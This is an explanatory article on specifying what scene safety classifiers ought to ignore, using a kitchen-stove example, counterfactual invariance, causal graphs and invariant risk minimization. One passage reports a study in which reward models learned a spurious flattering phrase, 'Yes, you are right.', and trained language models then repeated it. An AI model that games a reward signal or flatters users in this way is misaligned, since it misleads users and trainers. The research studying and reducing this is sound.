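# Specifying which scene changes a safety judgment must be invariant to

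## Safety judgments about scenes and the causal terms needed to discuss them

A safety classifier for scenes is a program that takes an image or a description of a situation, along with any accompanying instruction, and returns a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe". The verdict may concern the scene itself or a proposed action in it. A good classifier changes its verdict when the danger changes but not when only irrelevant details change. Ordinary training doesn't directly enforce this, because it rewards a classifier for matching the labels on a large set of examples, and any feature that correlates with the labels helps it do so, even if that feature has nothing to do with danger. The theory of causation provides terms for specifying which changes should affect the verdict.

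### Uses

Companies that offer image generators run classifiers on both inputs and outputs. In the setup that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes, a monitoring model checks the user's text and images, blocks generation if any of it breaks the company's policy, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. A policy is a set of written rules defining which content or actions count as unsafe, and a guard model is a model that sorts inputs or outputs under a policy. Whether a picture is safe depends on the policy as well as on the picture. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies five policies to the same images, from very permissive to very strict. A picture of a couple embracing is fine by most people's standards but unsafe under the strictest policy, which forbids any physical intimacy.

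Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, describe a monitor for household robots that consists of two vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and answer in text. A small, fast model sorts each video frame into green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot at once and sounds an alarm. Yellow sends a short run of frames to a larger, slower model, which decides whether to intervene. Meanwhile, the small model keeps checking and can still stop the robot. Sometimes the verdict changes only because of who is in the room. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's model for directing robots halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Other verdicts concern a proposed action. For example, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, note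 that a robot should not hand a hot cup of coffee to a child.

Laboratories and roads both require safety judgments, but researchers draw the line between safe and unsafe differently in the two settings. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) considers cameras that continuously check a laboratory for problems such as incompatible chemicals stored together. It counts a scene as hazardous only if a violation or an incident is already present, such as missing protective equipment or a spill. A beaker isn't a hazard merely because it can break. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser standard to photographs of Bangladeshi roads. A pedestrian partly hidden behind a vehicle may be in no immediate danger of a collision, but the scene counts as hazardous, with a "latent" risk, because a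 careful driver would slow down. *DriveSafe* (Artham, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2026) also requires the model to locate the hazardous object, identify the unsafe behavior it implies and recommend what the driver should do.

Neither standard is wrong, and causal theory doesn't determine which to use, so "the correct verdict" is undefined until someone chooses one. The looser standard suits prevention better. It defines a hazard as a state of affairs in the scene that could lead to harm, whether or not harm has begun.

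### A kitchen with five variables

A kitchen with a pan of water on the stove can be described with five yes/no variables: burner lit, pan handle sticking out over the edge, child within reach, warning sticker on the wall, and wall painted blue. The scene is unsafe if the first three are all true, and safe otherwise.

The example is realistic. Pelizzo, Calcaterra and colleagues (2025), in *Burns in Early Childhood*, cite data that put over half of children's burns in the kitchen, and they list children pulling containers toward themselves among the usual ways scalds happen. San Bernardino County's *Burn Prevention Helpful Tips* (2026) advises turning pot handles away from the edge and keeping a "kid-free zone" of at least three feet around the stove. Each measure removes one of the conditions in the example.

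Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the rule becomes a multiplication:

*unsafe = burner lit × handle projecting × child within reach*

A change to the scene is safety-relevant if it alters the correct verdict and safety-irrelevant if it does not. The table lists some single changes. The sticker and the wall can have any value except where a row changes them.

| Starting scene | Single change | Correct verdict | Does it change? |
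|---|---|---|---|
| Burner lit, handle projecting, no child | Child arrives | Safe, then unsafe | Yes |
| Burner off, handle projecting, no child | Child arrives | Safe throughout | No |
| Burner lit, handle turned in, no child | Child arrives | Safe throughout | No |
| Burner lit, handle projecting, child in reach | Someone turns the handle in | Unsafe, then safe | Yes |
| Burner lit, handle projecting, child in reach | Someone takes the sticker down | Unsafe throughout | No |
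| Burner lit, handle projecting, child in reach | Someone paints the blue wall white | Unsafe throughout | No |

A child walks up to the stove in each of the first three rows, but this matters in only one of them. Whether a change is relevant therefore depends on its context, not just on which variable changes. We can call the sticker an "irrelevant variable" because no setting of the other four variables makes it matter, but calling the child a "relevant variable" would ignore the two rows where the child's approach doesn't matter.

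Five yes/no variables give 32 possible kitchens, of which 4 are unsafe. There are 80 pairs of kitchens that differ in exactly one variable, 16 for each variable. Changing the burner, the handle or the child's presence alters the correct verdict in 4 of that variable's 16 pairs, so 12 of the 80 pairs are safety-relevant and 68 are not. Of those 68, 32 involve the sticker or the wall, and the other 36 involve the burner, the handle or the child in kitchens where some other condition for danger is missing. Ignoring every sticker and paint change therefore covers fewer than half of the changes a classifier should ignore. A classifier that did this but raised the alarm whenever a child was within reach, regardless of the burner and the handle, would still react wrongly to 12 of the other 36.

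The example assumes that a pan is dangerously hot exactly when its burner is lit and that nobody is there to step in. In a real kitchen, a pan stays hot for a while after someone turns the burner off, and an adult may be holding the child's hand. Causal models always rest on background assumptions like these, and much of the practical trouble with them comes from assumptions people made without noticing.

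### Causal terms

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The kitchen's graph has three arrows, which run from the burner, the handle and the child to the hazard. None runs from the sticker or the wall. (In a real house a sticker might move the cook to turn the handle in, and the graph would then need an arrow from sticker to handle. The example leaves that out.)

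In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first makes a difference to the second for at least one setting of all the other variables. The change need not make a difference for every setting, or even most. The graph also doesn't show how the causes combine, so the same three arrows would fit a kitchen in which any one of the three conditions was dangerous by itself.

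That information is in the equations. The encyclopedia gives the example of a gas grill, in which the flame equals the gas level times the igniter, and how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. If any of these factors is zero, no meat gets cooked. The kitchen equations also multiply their variables, which is why the child's arrival matters in one row of the table but not in the next two.

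An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the mechanisms that determine the others unchanged. For example, carrying the child out of the room leaves the burner as it was. By contrast, comparing photographs that happen to include a child with photographs that don't could mix the effect of the child with the effect of the burner, because children may be in the kitchen mostly around dinnertime, when more burners are lit.

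A counterfactual is a claim about how things would have been in the same scene if something in it had been different, such as "this kitchen would have been safe if the handle had pointed inward". Two versions of one example that differ only in a chosen feature make a counterfactual pair, and each row of the table describes one. People were testing classifiers with such pairs before there was much theory for doing so. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give the example of a program that rates the sentiment of reviews. The rating should not change if "tasty Mexican food" is replaced with "tasty Indian food".

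A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Suppose that an archive took all its photographs of dangerous kitchens from a fire-safety center, where staff staged them on a set with a warning sticker on the wall, and its photographs of safe kitchens from property listings. The sticker would predict "unsafe" almost perfectly, but removing it would not make the kitchen any less dangerous. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the usual scientific sense of the word, in which a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, perhaps because a third variable drives both of the others, and the test is whether intervening on one changes the other. In the archive, the third variable is where the photograph came from.

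Machine-learning researchers often use "spurious" more loosely. For Veitch and colleagues, a spurious correlation is, informally, a model's dependence on something in the input that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter, and they leave some of these judgments to the analyst and the application. Toys on the kitchen floor do not cause scalds, so they are spurious on the causal test. But they are decent evidence that a small child is just outside the picture, and a cautious parent would take note of them. Whether a classifier should do so depends on whether its job includes guessing at what lies outside the picture.

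An environment is a data source, such as one site or one camera, with its own correlations between features and labels. The archive is one environment, and a set of cameras in family homes would be another. In the homes, the sticker might well be correlated with safety, if the parents who put up stickers also turn the handles in. The correlation would then be the reverse of the one in the archive, while the equation for the hazard would stay the same. Roads also differ in this way. Al Maruf and colleagues worry that a VLM may assume there are zebra crossings, lane boundaries and traffic signals on Bangladeshi roads that have none.

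### Two errors and two lists

The equation for the hazard determines how the correct verdict depends on the scene, while training determines how the classifier's verdict depends on it. Veitch and colleagues also distinguish the two, because an invariance requirement applies to the predicted label, while people's intuitions about which changes are harmless come from the true label.

After a single change to the scene, the classifier can be wrong in two ways. It may flip its verdict over a change that doesn't affect safety, such as someone taking down the sticker, or it may keep its verdict at "safe" when the child walks up to a lit burner and a handle that sticks out.

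The first error can be dangerous as well as a nuisance. When a verdict flips after an irrelevant change, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and it may be the "safe" one. A classifier that relies on the sticker raises a false alarm over a cold stove with a sticker above it, but it also passes a scene where a child is reaching for the handle of a boiling pan if the kitchen has no sticker.

In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) name two failures of models that carry out instructions. Unsafe compliance is following an instruction despite a hazard in the scene, and over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. In their example, the instruction is to put the items on the counter into a glass jar. This is safe if the items are candies, but dangerous if they are laundry detergent pods and there is a children's label near the jar. They write the judgment as P(Safe | I, Q), the probability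 that carrying out the instruction Q is safe given the image I, so it depends on the scene as well as the instruction.

Either error is easy to avoid if we accept the other. A classifier that calls every kitchen safe will never change its judgment because of a sticker or a coat of paint, and it is right about 28 of the 32 kitchens. But it misses all four unsafe kitchens, which are the ones it would be installed to detect.

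So a designer needs two lists, one of changes the classifier should ignore and one of changes it should respond to. The causal graph supplies part of the first list: the sticker and the wall have no arrows, so the classifier should always ignore them. The rest of that list and all of the second also require the equation, because their entries carry conditions. For example, the classifier should respond to the child's arrival when the burner is lit and the handle projects, but ignore it when the stove is cold. Veitch and colleagues formally defined what it means to ignore a variable, which they call counterfactual invariance, but conditions that involve several factors at once need more than that definition. It remains an open question whether anyone can write both lists in causal terms before training starts, for scenes much messier than this kitchen, and whether training can then make a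 classifier follow them. Writing the lists before training is important because spurious correlations have what Veitch and colleagues call "a know-it-when-you-see-it character", and a list that grows only after failures gives no protection against the next one.

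## Counterfactual invariance: a formal statement of what a classifier should ignore

The list of changes to ignore needs an exact form before anyone can train or test a classifier on it. Veitch and colleagues give it one with three symbols. X is the input, here the scene. Z is a variable that should not influence the prediction, such as the sticker on the kitchen wall. X(z) is the scene we would have seen if someone had set Z to the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

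*f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,*

apart from cases that have zero probability. In the kitchen, every scene must get the same verdict with the sticker up as with the sticker down.

The condition applies to each scene separately. A classifier can flag the same share of kitchens with stickers as without and still fail, if removing a sticker changes its verdict on any kitchen. The condition also doesn't require verdicts to be correct. A classifier that calls every kitchen safe satisfies it for any Z, so the definition can only express what a classifier should ignore.

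### Changing Z and nothing else

An intervention on the sticker leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, but the things the sticker affects can still change. Suppose the cook turns pan handles inward on seeing a warning sticker. Adding the sticker then also turns the handle inward. An invariant classifier must give this scene the same verdict as the scene with no sticker and a projecting handle, so here it must ignore the handle too. If the burner is lit and a child is within reach, one of those verdicts is wrong. A designer who only wants the classifier to disregard the sticker's appearance should define Z as whether a sticker is visible in the picture, after the cook has reacted.

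The notation X(z) also assumes that setting Z to z produces a single scene. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this assumption usually fails for text. One can change a patient's gender in a medical question by swapping pronouns or by stating the gender outright, and a language model may react to the wording instead of the gender. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, a difference well within chance. They therefore recommend comparing every targeted edit with harmless edits of about the same size. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of medical models this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect of the targeted edit. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a task where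 models guess people's occupations from their biographies.

The same problem arises with stickers, which can be peeled off, covered with a towel or retouched out of the photograph. A test that retouches stickers should also retouch something equally harmless, such as a patch of bare wall. If both edits flip the verdict equally often, the classifier has no special dependence on stickers. The flips are still mistakes, because neither edit changed the danger, but they need a different remedy.

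### Two causal graphs

Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts by its causal relations with Z and with the label Y. The unaffected part, written X_Z^⊥, is the part that Z does not affect. The other two are features that Z may affect but that have no causal link to the label, such as the sticker's own pixels, and features with a causal link to both. The burner, the handle and the child all belong to the unaffected part if the cook ignores stickers, but the handle does not belong to it if the cook reacts to them. As long as Z has discrete values, a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its verdict depends only on the unaffected part. Nobody has to list what that part contains, which would be impractical for a photograph or a page of text.

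The definition's implications for ordinary data depend on how the label came about. Veitch and colleagues consider two causal graphs. In the first, the input causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. In the second, the label causes the input, as when a film reviewer has a star rating in mind and writes the text to explain it.

In either graph, Y and Z can be correlated without one affecting the other, through confounding or selection. With confounding, they share a cause. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also click "helpful" more readily. With selection, the data include an example only if it meets a condition that depends on both Y and Z. If a dataset contains only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only if they're excellent, then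 genre will predict the rating in that dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

The theorem uses the symbol ⊥ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given". If f is counterfactually invariant to Z, then:

1. If the label causes the input, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
2. If the input causes the label, and Y and Z are not subject to selection (though they may be confounded), f(X) ⊥ Z.
3. If the input causes the label, Y and Z are not confounded (though they may be subject to selection), and the association is "purely spurious", f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

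"Purely spurious" means that Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z. Given Z and the part of the input it does not affect, X_Z^⊥, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label Y.

The proof relies on the fact that an invariant classifier uses only the unaffected part of the input. In the second case, the graph makes that part independent of Z, so the verdict is also independent of Z. In the other two cases, the same reasoning shows that the verdict is independent of Z among examples with the same label.

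This is useful because an ordinary dataset never contains both X(z) and X(z′) for the same scene, so nobody can check the definition directly. Checking the independence conditions requires only a record of which scenes had stickers, what their labels were and what the classifier returned.

### The same sticker counts from two causes

Take 1,000 scenes, half of them unsafe, with stickers in 80% of the unsafe scenes and 20% of the safe ones.

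| Label | Sticker | No sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 400 | 100 |
| Safe | 100 | 400 |

A perfect classifier flags 400 of the 500 scenes with stickers (80%) and 100 of the 500 without (20%). Its verdicts therefore depend on Z overall, so f(X) ⊥ Z is false. But it flags every unsafe scene and no safe scene, with or without a sticker, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is true.

Forcing this classifier to satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z would cause many errors. It would have to flag the same share of scenes with and without stickers. If that share were 20%, it could flag only 100 of the scenes with stickers and would miss 300 dangerous ones. If it were 80%, it would have to flag 400 of the scenes without stickers and raise 300 false alarms. Any share in between also gives at least 300 errors, and any share outside that range gives more. So even the best classifier that meets the condition misjudges 30% of the scenes.

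The conditional requirement, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, suits data in which stickers are correlated with actual danger, a pattern that selection can produce. Suppose an archivist starts with 1,600 photographs, 400 for each combination of danger and sticker, and keeps all the dangerous kitchens with stickers and all the safe ones without, but only a quarter of the others. The result is the table above, although stickers and danger were unrelated in the original collection.

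The same table can come from data in which stickers are unrelated to danger. Suppose two sites each photograph 500 kitchens, with the same range of danger at both. One site puts stickers on its walls and has strict annotators, who label all but the least dangerous fifth unsafe. The other site has no stickers and lenient annotators, who label only the most dangerous fifth unsafe. The site is a confounder because it determines both whether there are stickers and how strictly annotators label.

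A classifier that ignores stickers and flags the more dangerous half of all kitchens will flag half the kitchens at each site, so f(X) ⊥ Z holds. The conditional requirement fails, because among scenes labeled unsafe, the classifier flags 250 of the 400 with stickers but all 100 without. Training it to equalize those rates would make it depend on the sticker.

The counts of labels and stickers are identical in the two stories, so a designer can't use them to decide which condition to impose. If stickers are correlated with both danger and strict labeling, an invariant classifier may satisfy neither condition.

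### Which graph fits a safety label

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) say that an image causes its label if digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. They apply this test to photographs of skin lesions. When a doctor judges a lesion benign, suspicious or malignant by its appearance, editing the photograph could change the label. It would not change a label that comes from a biopsy, which detects the disease that is a cause of the lesion's appearance. The same photographs can therefore fit either causal graph, depending on how they were labeled.

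By this test, most safety labels are effects of the image. An annotator looks at the picture of the kitchen and applies a policy, and would have called the scene safe if someone had edited the picture to turn the handle inward. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) likewise classifies labels that people add to existing text as effects of the text. But a label taken from a gas detector, or from a record of who was scalded, would stay the same however the photograph was edited, because it records the physical hazard that produced the pixels.

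Many cases are harder to place. Castro and colleagues mention radiologists who base their reports on blood tests as well as the scan, and experts whose image readings match biopsy results closely enough to replace them. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) notes a similar ambiguity in text, where a review can be both an effect of the writer's opinion and the cause of an annotator's label. According to *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, people also combine datasets of both kinds without regard for the difference.

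Case 2 of the theorem, which requires f(X) ⊥ Z, is the wrong choice for the fire-safety center's staged photographs, even though annotators read the image. The center influences both the sticker and the danger in the picture, whereas case 2 allows a common cause of the sticker and the label only if it does not act through the part of the picture that the sticker leaves unaffected. Veitch and colleagues call this restriction the main limitation of their paper and warn that when it fails, their procedure discards more information than necessary. In the 1,000 scenes above, requiring f(X) ⊥ Z would produce 300 wrong verdicts.

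*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) offers a third view, in which hidden variables cause both the image and the label. If labeling errors are small, the label can stand in for the hidden variables, and the problem reduces to the graph where the label causes the input. This view suits physical hazards well, because the burner, the handle and the child produce both the pixels and, through the annotator, the label. If the annotators are careful and all follow one policy, we can treat their label as the hazard itself and impose f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

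For safety data, then, the causal direction between picture and label may matter less than the source of the correlation with the sticker. The conditional requirement is the better choice if stickers are correlated with danger, while f(X) ⊥ Z is better if they are correlated only with strict labeling. The second case is a practical concern wherever data sources follow different labeling policies.

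Even the conditional requirement depends on dangerous kitchens with stickers resembling those without them in every other respect that affects the verdict. A staged set may not meet this condition. For example, if all its dangerous pans are large and shiny, an imperfect classifier may catch more hazards in that set for reasons unrelated to the sticker.

### Training with the implied conditions

Veitch and colleagues enforce a condition by adding a penalty to the ordinary training objective. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of the classifier's outputs for different values of Z. The marginal version compares all examples with Z = 0 to all examples with Z = 1. The conditional version makes this comparison separately for each label and sums the results.

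They tried both penalties on BERT, a language model they fine-tuned as a text classifier. In one experiment, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in clothing reviews, and made the suffix correlate with the review's rating. The label causes the input in this data, so the theorem supports using the conditional penalty. They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted rating changed. With the conditional penalty, the rate fell to 1.4%. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and making the predictions stable with that penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In another experiment, on real reviews where the product category shaped the text, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to irrelevant edits than it was without a penalty.

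In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a test with the same proportions as the sticker example, using reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They took pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained language models on the resulting scores and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, for 92.67% of the questions, all 50 answers contained the phrase. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%.

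Wang and colleagues derived the marginal condition from their causal graph and added the conditional one as a variant. But they placed the phrase according to which answer was already preferred, so the sticker calculation would predict the conditional penalty's advantage. The conditional penalty did not do best on every measure. On film reviews that mentioned a planted concept such as music, it reduced dependence on the concept the most, but average accuracy fell to about 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% with the marginal penalty. Even a matching penalty can be too strong. In one experiment by Veitch and colleagues, too heavy a penalty produced a classifier that gave every input the same label.

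The reward for meeting the right condition is stable performance when the spurious correlation changes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, uses the theorem for this purpose. If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the overall share of each verdict is

*P(f(X) = v) = Σ P(f(X) = v | Y = y) × P(Y = y),*

where the sum runs over the labels y. Z has dropped out. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of dangerous kitchens and clears 90% of safe ones, with or without a sticker. It will be 90% accurate in the archive, and also in family homes where stickers go with safety, as long as its hit rates carry over. A classifier that reads only the sticker is 80% accurate in the archive, but 20% accurate in homes where the proportions are reversed. Veitch and colleagues saw a decline of this kind in practice. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether readers would find a review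 helpful, on data where positive reviews were helpful only 30% of the time. When the figure rose to 80%, its accuracy was worse than chance.

They also prove that, under certain conditions on the causal graph and if the overall share of each label stays the same, the most accurate invariant classifier in the training data remains the most accurate invariant classifier after such a shift. A classifier that isn't invariant may do better. For example, a lamp might light only when the burner is on and the lamp is plugged in. In every kitchen, a lit lamp then proves that the burner is on, but a classifier that is invariant to whether the lamp is plugged in can't use the light. Invariance gives the best worst-case performance only when the association is purely spurious and each value of Z occurs with more than one label.

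All of this assumes that Z is recorded. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) takes counterfactual invariance as the goal even without a record of Z, and examines when methods that compare several environments approximate it.

### Independence without invariance

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) generalize the theorem by showing that a counterfactually invariant verdict is independent of Z given any set of variables that removes confounding between the verdict and Z. They then prove that no collection of independence conditions puts any limit on how often the verdict changes when Z does.

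Their main example has one binary cause and one binary effect. If the cause is a sticker and the effect is the verdict, each scene is one of four types: always "safe", always "unsafe", "unsafe" only with a sticker, or "unsafe" only without one. If a classifier flags half the scenes with stickers and half of those without, the scenes could be an even mix of the first two types, where adding or removing a sticker never changes the verdict, or of the last two, where it always does. Ordinary data look the same in both cases.

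Such a classifier is easy to build. Suppose half of all kitchens have blue walls and half have white, and wall color has nothing to do with stickers or danger. The classifier flags kitchens with a sticker and white walls, and kitchens with no sticker and blue walls. Among both dangerous and safe kitchens, it flags half of those with stickers and half of those without. It therefore satisfies both f(X) ⊥ Z and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, but adding or removing a sticker always reverses its verdict.

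This classifier is also right only half the time. Higher accuracy can limit how many verdicts change with the sticker, which independence alone doesn't do. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of the scenes in each of the four cells of the sticker table, and that dangerous kitchens with and without stickers are otherwise alike, as are safe ones. Changing the sticker can then flip at most 10% of verdicts, which happens if the 5% of scenes it gets wrong with the sticker are different from the 5% it gets wrong without it. Fawkes and Evans's result is a strong reason not to accept an independence test as proof of invariance, but it is less worrying for a classifier that is accurate in every cell, including the rare ones.

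*DISCO* (2025) proves that independence does have some counterfactual consequences. Assuming a graph in which the label causes the image, certain indirect and spurious effects on the prediction are zero if the prediction is independent of the other recorded attributes given the label. These are effects on probabilities, not on the verdict for each scene. The classifier with the wall-color rule would meet the independence condition if the analyst had recorded only stickers, but not if the analyst had also recorded wall color.

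A second result from Fawkes and Evans is more troubling for images. For almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that use only inputs Z does not affect. A sticker changes a small patch of pixels and perhaps some reflections, but lighting changes every pixel. Read literally, the result would mean that only a classifier that always gives the same verdict could be exactly invariant to lighting.

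"Almost all" allows exceptions, though, and Fawkes and Evans give one. If Z adds either 0 or 2 to a whole number, Z affects the number but not whether it is odd or even. Photographs may well be exceptions of this sort, because dimming the lights changes the brightness of a pan handle but not where it points. A real classifier may not be able to recover the direction exactly under every lighting condition, so a designer may have to settle for verdicts that rarely change.

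### Uninformative features and invariant ones

Collecting data in which the sticker doesn't predict the label doesn't ensure that the label is invariant to the sticker. Eisenstein distinguishes these two properties, neither of which implies the other. A feature is uninformative if knowing it alone doesn't change the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature would not change the label of any example.

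In Eisenstein's restaurant-review example, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so the word "pizza" predicts a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence doesn't make the sentence negative, so the word is informative even though the label is invariant to it. Negation is the opposite case. Suppose half the sentences contain "isn't" instead of "is", in equal shares of the positive and negative reviews. Then neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but changing "is delicious" to "isn't delicious" still reverses it.

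Traffic rules give a safety example of the same kind. Driving on the left is dangerous in a country that drives on the right, and vice versa. In a dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations of road side and country, neither feature predicts danger on its own, but changing either one always changes the correct verdict. A designer who looked for features uncorrelated with the label would wrongly conclude that the classifier should ignore both.

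Balancing the data can therefore remove the correlation that leads a classifier to rely on stickers, but a lack of correlation is not evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Eisenstein adds that individual features will correlate with labels in nearly all datasets, and concludes that defining a spurious correlation meaningfully requires knowledge of the subject. In the kitchen example, this means knowing that stickers don't heat pans.

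### Requiring invariance only where it applies

The definition requires invariance to Z in every scene, which is right for the sticker but wrong for the child. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, apply the requirement selectively. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts for a language model that differ only in a person's race or gender. Using a policy they developed with domain experts, they labeled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct answer must contain. They require invariance only for the pairs where it doesn't.

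They also had to loosen the equality, because two good free-text answers rarely match word for word. Instead of f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), they ask that the model's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone have approximately the same distribution for both prompts. During training, they use a reward model's score as a proxy for these qualities. Their reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person, so their final method scores both answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "she" and "he". Their methods reduced the differences between the paired answers without lowering overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers where race or gender was relevant.

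A safety verdict is simpler than free text, so the definition can still require strict equality. The kitchen version would require the same verdict before and after a child walks up to a cold stove, but would drop that requirement when the burner is lit and the handle projects. This covers the conditional entries on the list of changes to ignore, which a single Z for all scenes cannot do. Someone still has to decide which pairs of scenes must get the same verdict. Demir and colleagues used their written policy for this, and a designer of kitchen classifiers would need either the equation for the hazard or people who can judge the scenes without one.

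## Invariant risk minimization: learning what to ignore from several environments

The penalties in the previous section require someone to suspect that stickers matter and record which photographs contain them. No designer will think of every such feature in advance. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs only photographs from several environments and a record of where each came from. A boiling pan within a child's reach is dangerous everywhere, but the correlation between stickers and danger will probably differ between environments. A training method that kept only the correlations that hold equally in all environments would ignore stickers without anyone having to identify them.

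### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians first tried this idea on tables of measured variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with an outcome and a list of its possible causes. They assume that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, even if the causes are more common in some environments than in others. Their method tests whether each subset of the possible causes has the same relation to the outcome in all environments. It returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

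This rule is deliberately cautious. The set of true causes passes the test with a probability the user chooses, say 95%, and whenever it passes, the method can't return a false cause. The chance of naming a false cause is therefore at most 5%.

Suppose two sites record the five kitchen variables and whether each kitchen was dangerous. The sticker alone fails if it accompanies danger more often at one site than at the other. The burner, handle and child pass together because the equation for the hazard is the same at both sites. But if a child is equally likely to be near such a stove at both sites, the burner and handle also pass without the child, and the method leaves the child out of its answer. With only one site, it returns nothing. Similar environments make the method's answer less informative but not incorrect.

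Each added variable doubles the number of subsets to test, and someone must already have measured the variables. A photograph supplies only pixels, which don't cause scalds.

### The IRM objective

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the idea to neural networks that learn their own features. They divide a classifier into two parts. A representation Φ turns the photograph into features, and a final classifier w turns the features into a verdict. R_e(w∘Φ) is the average loss of the two together in environment e. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), makes the loss as small as possible on all the data pooled together. IRM adds a constraint:

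*minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w also minimizes R_e(w′∘Φ) among all classifiers w′, for every training environment e.*

So a single w must be the best classifier at each site, given the features that Φ supplies. For the usual loss functions, this means that scenes with the same features must have the same average label at every site where those features occur. Suppose Φ's only feature is whether there is a sticker, and 80% of the scenes with stickers are unsafe at one site and 90% at another. The best classifier for the second site then gives scenes with stickers a higher probability of being unsafe than the best classifier for the first. No single w is best at both, so Φ has to leave the sticker out.

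The conditional requirement from the previous section, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, compares verdicts among scenes with the same label, whereas IRM compares labels among scenes with the same features. IRM therefore allows one site's dangerous scenes to be more blatant than another's, which would violate the conditional requirement.

The constraint is hard to compute because checking it requires solving a separate optimization problem at every site whenever Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues first replaced it with a penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, for how far w is from being the best classifier at each site. Squared distance between w and the site's best classifier is a poor measure of this, even in a simple linear case. As Φ shrinks a spurious feature toward zero, the feature's weight in each site's best classifier grows to compensate, so the penalty jumps at the representation that IRM should find.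 They therefore measured how badly w violates the equations that a best linear classifier must satisfy, which changes smoothly.

That left a loophole. Shrinking all the features and enlarging w to match leaves every prediction the same but lowers the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing w. They proved that for linear predictors, w can simply be the number 1, with Φ producing the final score. In this form, the penalty is the squared slope of the loss as w moves away from 1, which is easy to compute for other loss functions too. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

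*minimize Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²] over Φ.*

Raising w slightly above 1 makes every score a little more confident. If that would lower the loss at some site, the classifier is underconfident there, and IRMv1 penalizes it. IRMv1 also penalizes overconfidence at a site. When λ is zero, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

Suppose the labels are +1 for "unsafe" and −1 for "safe", and a classifier scores scenes c if they contain a sticker and −c if they don't. If stickers match the labels in 80% of scenes at one site and 90% at another, the slopes for squared loss are c(c − 0.6) and c(c − 0.8). Only c = 0 makes both slopes zero, so a heavy penalty forces the classifier to ignore the sticker. If a feature instead matches the label in 75% of scenes at both sites, both slopes are c(c − 0.5), and the classifier can use the feature with c = 0.5.

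### Colored MNIST and stickers at two sites

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labeled the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They colored each digit red or green according to its final label, but swapped the colors in 20% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test environment, they swapped the colors in 90% of the images, which reversed the correlation between color and label.

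Because of the flipped labels, even a model that reads every digit correctly can match only 75% of the labels, while color matches 85% of them in training. A model trained only for accuracy should therefore rely mostly on color.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |
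| Best possible classifier that ignores color | 75% | 75% |

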